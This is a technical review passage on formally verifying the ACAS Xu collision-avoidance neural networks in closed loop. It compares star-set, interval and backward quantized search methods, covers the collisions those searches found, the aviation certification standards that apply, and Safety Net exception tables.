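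Half a million simulations would cover this region densely, with starting positions less than 3 ft apart if arranged in a grid. If the positions were instead chosen at random and none led to a collision, one could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6 in a million starting positions are unsafe, which corresponds to an area of about 23 square feet. Lopez and colleagues accept that a small number of simulations may be enough for a first assessment, but not for a safety-critical system.

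Set-based methods have only a modest practical advantage over simulation when just two quantities are uncertain, particularly in the case of nnenum, whose error is unbounded. The advantage is larger when more quantities vary, because 520,000 simulations spread over five dimensions cover only about 14 values in each, which leaves large gaps. The ten encounters do not show how either tool would perform with more uncertain quantities, because the speeds, headings and intruder's position are all fixed.

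### An earlier attempt with intervals

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, had already analysed the same five networks in a closed loop. They represented sets as boxes, with a separate range for each variable, and used ReluVal to calculate the networks' outputs. Boxes take little computation but cannot represent how variables depend on each other. To limit computation further, the program kept at most five boxes per control step and merged the closest ones that shared an advisory, which made the approximation looser.

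Clavière and colleagues used much broader starting conditions. The intruder could start anywhere on a circle of 8,000 ft around the ownship, on any heading that took it into the circle. The speeds were fixed at 700 ft/s for the ownship and 600 ft/s for the intruder. They divided these conditions into 198,764 cells and split a cell further if the first attempt to verify it failed. After 12 days on a 24-core computer, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting conditions. Coverage was about 75% where the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere.

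In the journal version, Lopez and colleagues present their results as a marked improvement, writing that star sets verified the whole area in the seven encounters with an intruder at the side, while the interval method could verify only 75% of it. The two results are not directly comparable, because Clavière and colleagues did not analyse those encounters. Only three of the seven (Left Closing, Right Closing and Right Isosceles) start in the directions where the interval method's coverage was 75%. In the two "gaining" encounters, the intruder comes from behind, where that method's coverage was higher.

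The earlier problem was also harder in that the ownship could have much less time to avoid a collision. An intruder that appears head-on at 8,000 ft reaches the ownship in about six seconds, whereas the ownship had at least 100 seconds in the star-set study. In the earlier model, the first advisory takes effect after a one-second delay, so a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 500 ft before the intruder arrives, which is barely the required separation. Some of the unproved 9.7% may therefore be real collisions, which no verification method could prove safe.

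Star sets preserve relationships that boxes lose, so they should give tighter results on the same problem, but neither version of the paper tests this. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) described the star-set study as covering only "a few hundred feet of position uncertainty" around specific cases. That understates the 5,000 ft to either side, but the study did cover only a small part of the problem. They judged that the tools of the time could not verify the system over its full range of speeds, positions and headings. By then, Bak and Tran had found collisions elsewhere in that range.

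## Collisions found in the same networks, and what certification requires

Lopez and colleagues chose where each encounter started and followed the aircraft forwards. Bak and Tran instead began with every possible near mid-air collision (NMAC) and traced the aircraft back, second by second, to see whether it could have developed from a legitimate start, meaning one with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart. This let them cover every speed, direction and heading in the networks' operating range.

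### Searching backwards from a collision

To make the search manageable, Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's relative position, the ownship's heading and both speeds to a grid before running a network. They took the idea from Jia and Rinard's *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), which had applied it to open-loop properties. Rounding leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run the network on each one instead of analysing its neurons. On a network with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons, Jia and Rinard checked property 9 in 0.002 seconds, while ReluVal took 171 seconds.

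The closed-loop search works as follows:

1. Divide all NMAC states into cells. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always sit at the origin, flying east. Each cell also has a last advisory and specifies whether the aircraft are level with each other throughout or approaching vertically.
2. Take one cell and run the aircraft's motion back by one second under that advisory.
3. Find every rounded state that overlaps the result, and run on it each of the five networks that could have been in use.
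4. Keep only the parts where the network would have issued the advisory that the ownship followed.
5. Repeat from step 2 until nothing is left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart.

This search uses star sets, which Bak and Tran call AH-polytopes. Computing the motion backward is exact because their model is linear within each one-second control step.

If every cell runs out of predecessors, the rounded system is safe. This does not prove that the original networks are safe, because they may give different advice between grid points. A collision in the rounded system may also result from the rounding alone, so Bak and Tran simulated a starting point from each such path with the original networks. If the aircraft still collided, the counterexample was real, and anyone can check it by running the simulation. If not, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this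 process must end with either a safe rounded system or a real collision.

The safety proofs are also limited because the search checks separation only once a second, so it could miss an NMAC between checks. Bak and Tran point out that enlarging the sets would cover these gaps, but they did not do this.

### The collisions

The first attempt used a coarse grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells. Finding a collision that also occurred with the original networks usually took less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. As in the ten encounters, sensing was perfect, the intruder flew straight and the ownship followed every advisory immediately.

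In one case, the system caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The two aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship is flying at 114 ft/s and the intruder at 1,100 ft/s. The intruder starts 61,462 ft away, behind the ownship and slightly to its left. The ownship is about 2,200 ft clear of the intruder's track and moving away from it. If it kept flying straight, the aircraft would pass about 4,250 ft apart. At step 8, with the aircraft 54,540 ft apart, the system advises weak right, which turns the ownship back towards the track. The system repeats this advice for 47 steps, then switches between advising strong and weak right turns. By step 62, the ownship has turned through almost 90 degrees and the intruder is 253 ft away.

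In another case, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and a 1,113 ft/s intruder approaches from the left. The system advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still end up 309 ft apart. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so the turn can begin earlier, but the direction of the turn seems at least as important. The right turn takes the ownship largely along the intruder's track, whereas a weak left turn at the same moment would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 ft apart.

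A third collision involves a slower intruder, at 390 ft/s, and develops over 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from -180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the network's input the likely cause.

Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, they next restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe for all intruder speeds and directions. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. The rounded system was no longer safe at ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. The original networks also failed at 964 ft/s, though narrowly, with the aircraft 498.5 ft apart when they reached the same altitude.

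Random simulation can also find such collisions, but only the more common kinds. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million same-altitude encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch, or about one in 88,000 encounters. In these collisions, the intruder's mean speed was 998 ft/s and the ownship's was 133 ft/s. (The paper's text reverses this, describing the intruders as slow and the ownships as fast.) No collision in the 150 million runs involved an intruder slower than 928 ft/s, so simulation alone would have missed the case at 390 ft/s. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was only 0.07 collisions per batch.

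Compression may not have caused these failures. Bak and Tran do not report running the original lookup table on the same encounters, so the table might give the same bad advice. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the developers told Jia and Rinard that they could not release the training data for regulatory reasons.

### Why the ten encounters were still safe

These collisions do not contradict the earlier results, because none of them lies in the ten regions that Lopez and colleagues analysed. In the encounter where the system turns the ownship back into danger, the intruder is almost ten times as fast as the ownship, whereas the highest ratio in the ten encounters is about three. Eight of the ten also start with the aircraft 43,736 ft apart. By the time the aircraft in Bak and Tran's example are that close, the ownship has already turned 16.5 degrees in the wrong direction. The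 control step is also 2 seconds in the ten encounters but 1 second in Bak and Tran's example.

The networks compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu, as Bak and Tran note in their paper's title, so the collisions also don't show that the standardised system is unsafe. The standards body RTCA published its performance standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386, in December 2020, and the European equivalent is ED-275. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) list some of the requirements, including that the system combine horizontal with vertical advice, direct turns towards a target track angle, and have surveillance out to about 85,000 ft for head-on traffic.

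It also covers speeds only up to 600 knots, or 1,013 ft/s. Two of the three collisions described in detail above involve faster intruders, but the 390 ft/s intruder is well within the limit. The limit also makes the safety proof less useful, because almost all of the proof's ownship speed range, 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, lies above it.

### Does certification require exhaustive proof?

Lopez and colleagues assume that neural networks "cannot be certified for use on aircraft" unless they have been exhaustively verified. They cite no certification standard for this, and regulators have approved collision-avoidance systems without such proof.

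*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual certification process. Manufacturers, regulators, pilots and other groups first agree on a performance standard, which for ACAS X includes the decision logic as computer code. Aviation authorities then issue technical orders based on the standard, and manufacturers must show that their equipment complies and is suitable for a particular type of aircraft. The evidence comes mainly from simulations and flight tests. For ACAS Xa, the airliner version, developers flew 279 scripted encounters and later spent nine months testing the system in normal airspace. Formal methods can add guarantees that hold under stated assumptions.

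A common safety measure in this process is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions, as long as it prevents many more. A good risk ratio therefore doesn't rule out failures like the one in Bak and Tran's example, where the ownship is turned back into danger.

Neural networks are also hard to certify because conventional aviation software standards expect engineers to trace source code back to the requirements it implements, which they cannot do for a network's thousands of trained weights. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard to fill this gap, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Earlier papers call the US version AS6983.

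*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to US regulators by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, limits the standard's first issue to models that are trained on labelled examples and do not continue learning in service. The ACAS Xu networks meet both conditions. The draft also excludes functions above design assurance level C, on a scale from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, and a function classified that way would be outside the draft's scope. For the systems the draft does cover, the presentation describes safety in terms of "performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which falls well short of requiring exhaustive proof.

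The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

European regulators also rely on guidance that is still developing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, asks for evidence in proportion to the risk. It lists verification, robustness testing, control of training data and monitoring in service, but not formal proof. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reports plans for a second proposal in 2026 to bring them into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA also took comments until August on a new version of its AI concept paper, which extends to more kinds of AI and to operations without a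 human present.

The previous version of that concept paper comes closest to supporting the premise. According to Christensen and colleagues, its objectives are that developers put numerical bounds on how well a model generalises, verify the model against its requirements, and show that it behaves stably throughout its operating conditions. They argue that testing alone cannot meet these objectives. But the concept paper is guidance, and a developer could offer other kinds of evidence.

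The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, and much of the later work is research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The FAA's July report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), considers a learned system at level A, two levels above the limit in the SAE and EUROCAE draft.

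The premise is therefore too strong as a description of the rules. It is more reasonable as a design goal for these networks, because they replace a table in which engineers can check every entry.

### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

A design called a Safety Net is meant to preserve that advantage by combining a neural network with a small table of exceptions. During development, a program compares the network with the full lookup table and stores the correct advisory wherever they disagree. In flight, the system checks the exception table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The system can still give the right answers with a poor network, but it needs a larger exception table.

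Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS advises horizontal turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. The team ran the networks on every grid point of the tables. For comparison, the last row below gives the memory needed to store every advisory directly, at one byte per grid point.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
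| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks (MiB) | 3.22 | 1.44 |
| Exception tables (MiB) | 1.54 | 221.40 |
| Whole Safety Net (MiB) | 4.76 | 222.83 |
| All advisories stored directly (MiB) | 2.1 | 34.8 |

Both Safety Nets would fit on current aircraft computers, and computing an advisory takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. Christensen and colleagues compare the Safety Nets' sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and just over one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than the full system. HCAS, for instance, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 ft/s. As the last row shows, a plain list of advisories would take less memory than either Safety Net and give the same answers.

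More compact storage could shrink the VCAS version to an estimated 20 MiB, smaller than the plain list. Compression should also matter more at full scale, where Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion states for each ACAS Xu network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They have not built a Safety Net for that many states, and they caution that it would be considerably larger than the ones they tested.

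The system is guaranteed to give correct answers only at the grid points. Between them, it rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original table interpolates. An earlier Safety Net, from 2021, covered whole regions instead. Its developers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each one. They considered only aircraft at the same altitude, flying at two fixed speeds.

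The new networks also learn only which advisory is best, and discard the scores of the others. This makes them more accurate on the grid, but ACAS X uses those scores to handle sensor noise. It averages each advisory's score over the states the aircraft might be in, then picks the advisory with the best average. A network that outputs only the best advisory cannot reproduce this calculation.

A Safety Net copies the table's mistakes along with its correct answers. If following the table would steer an aircraft into danger, following a perfect copy would too, and only a closed-loop analysis or simulation would reveal the problem.

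### What a star-set proof could contribute

Star sets could help with both gaps. For single decisions, they could do the box-by-box comparison and show that a network agrees with the table throughout a region. The exact method could also identify which part of a box is wrong, so the exception table need not cover the whole box. In a closed loop, a star-set proof could help show that the system meets a specific safety requirement, such as staying 500 ft away from a straight-flying intruder under stated conditions. An applicant could present this proof alongside simulations and flight tests, which cover more realistic behaviour.

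The existing closed-loop proofs leave out much of what a certifier would need to consider. They do not cover the averaging of scores over uncertain positions, or any delay before the ownship turns. Today's airliner system allows a pilot five seconds to respond, and an aircraft flying at 600 ft/s travels 3,000 ft in that time. The proofs also do not cover intruders that manoeuvre, which may turn towards the ownship while trying to avoid it.

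Star sets could represent some of these effects. Sensor error would widen the range of inputs at each step, and a delay would keep the old advisory in force for longer. But the sets would grow, and NNV already needed 39 hours per encounter without these effects.

Floating-point error can also make a proof wrong about the real aircraft. A verification tool may assume exact arithmetic, but an aircraft computer rounds the result of each operation, which can reverse the ranking of two advisories with nearly equal scores. Jia and Rinard avoid this problem by running every rounded input through the same software that the aircraft would use. Bak and Tran's method has the same advantage for the networks, but it calculates the aircraft's motion and the shapes of the sets in floating-point arithmetic, so those parts of the proof would need separate checks.
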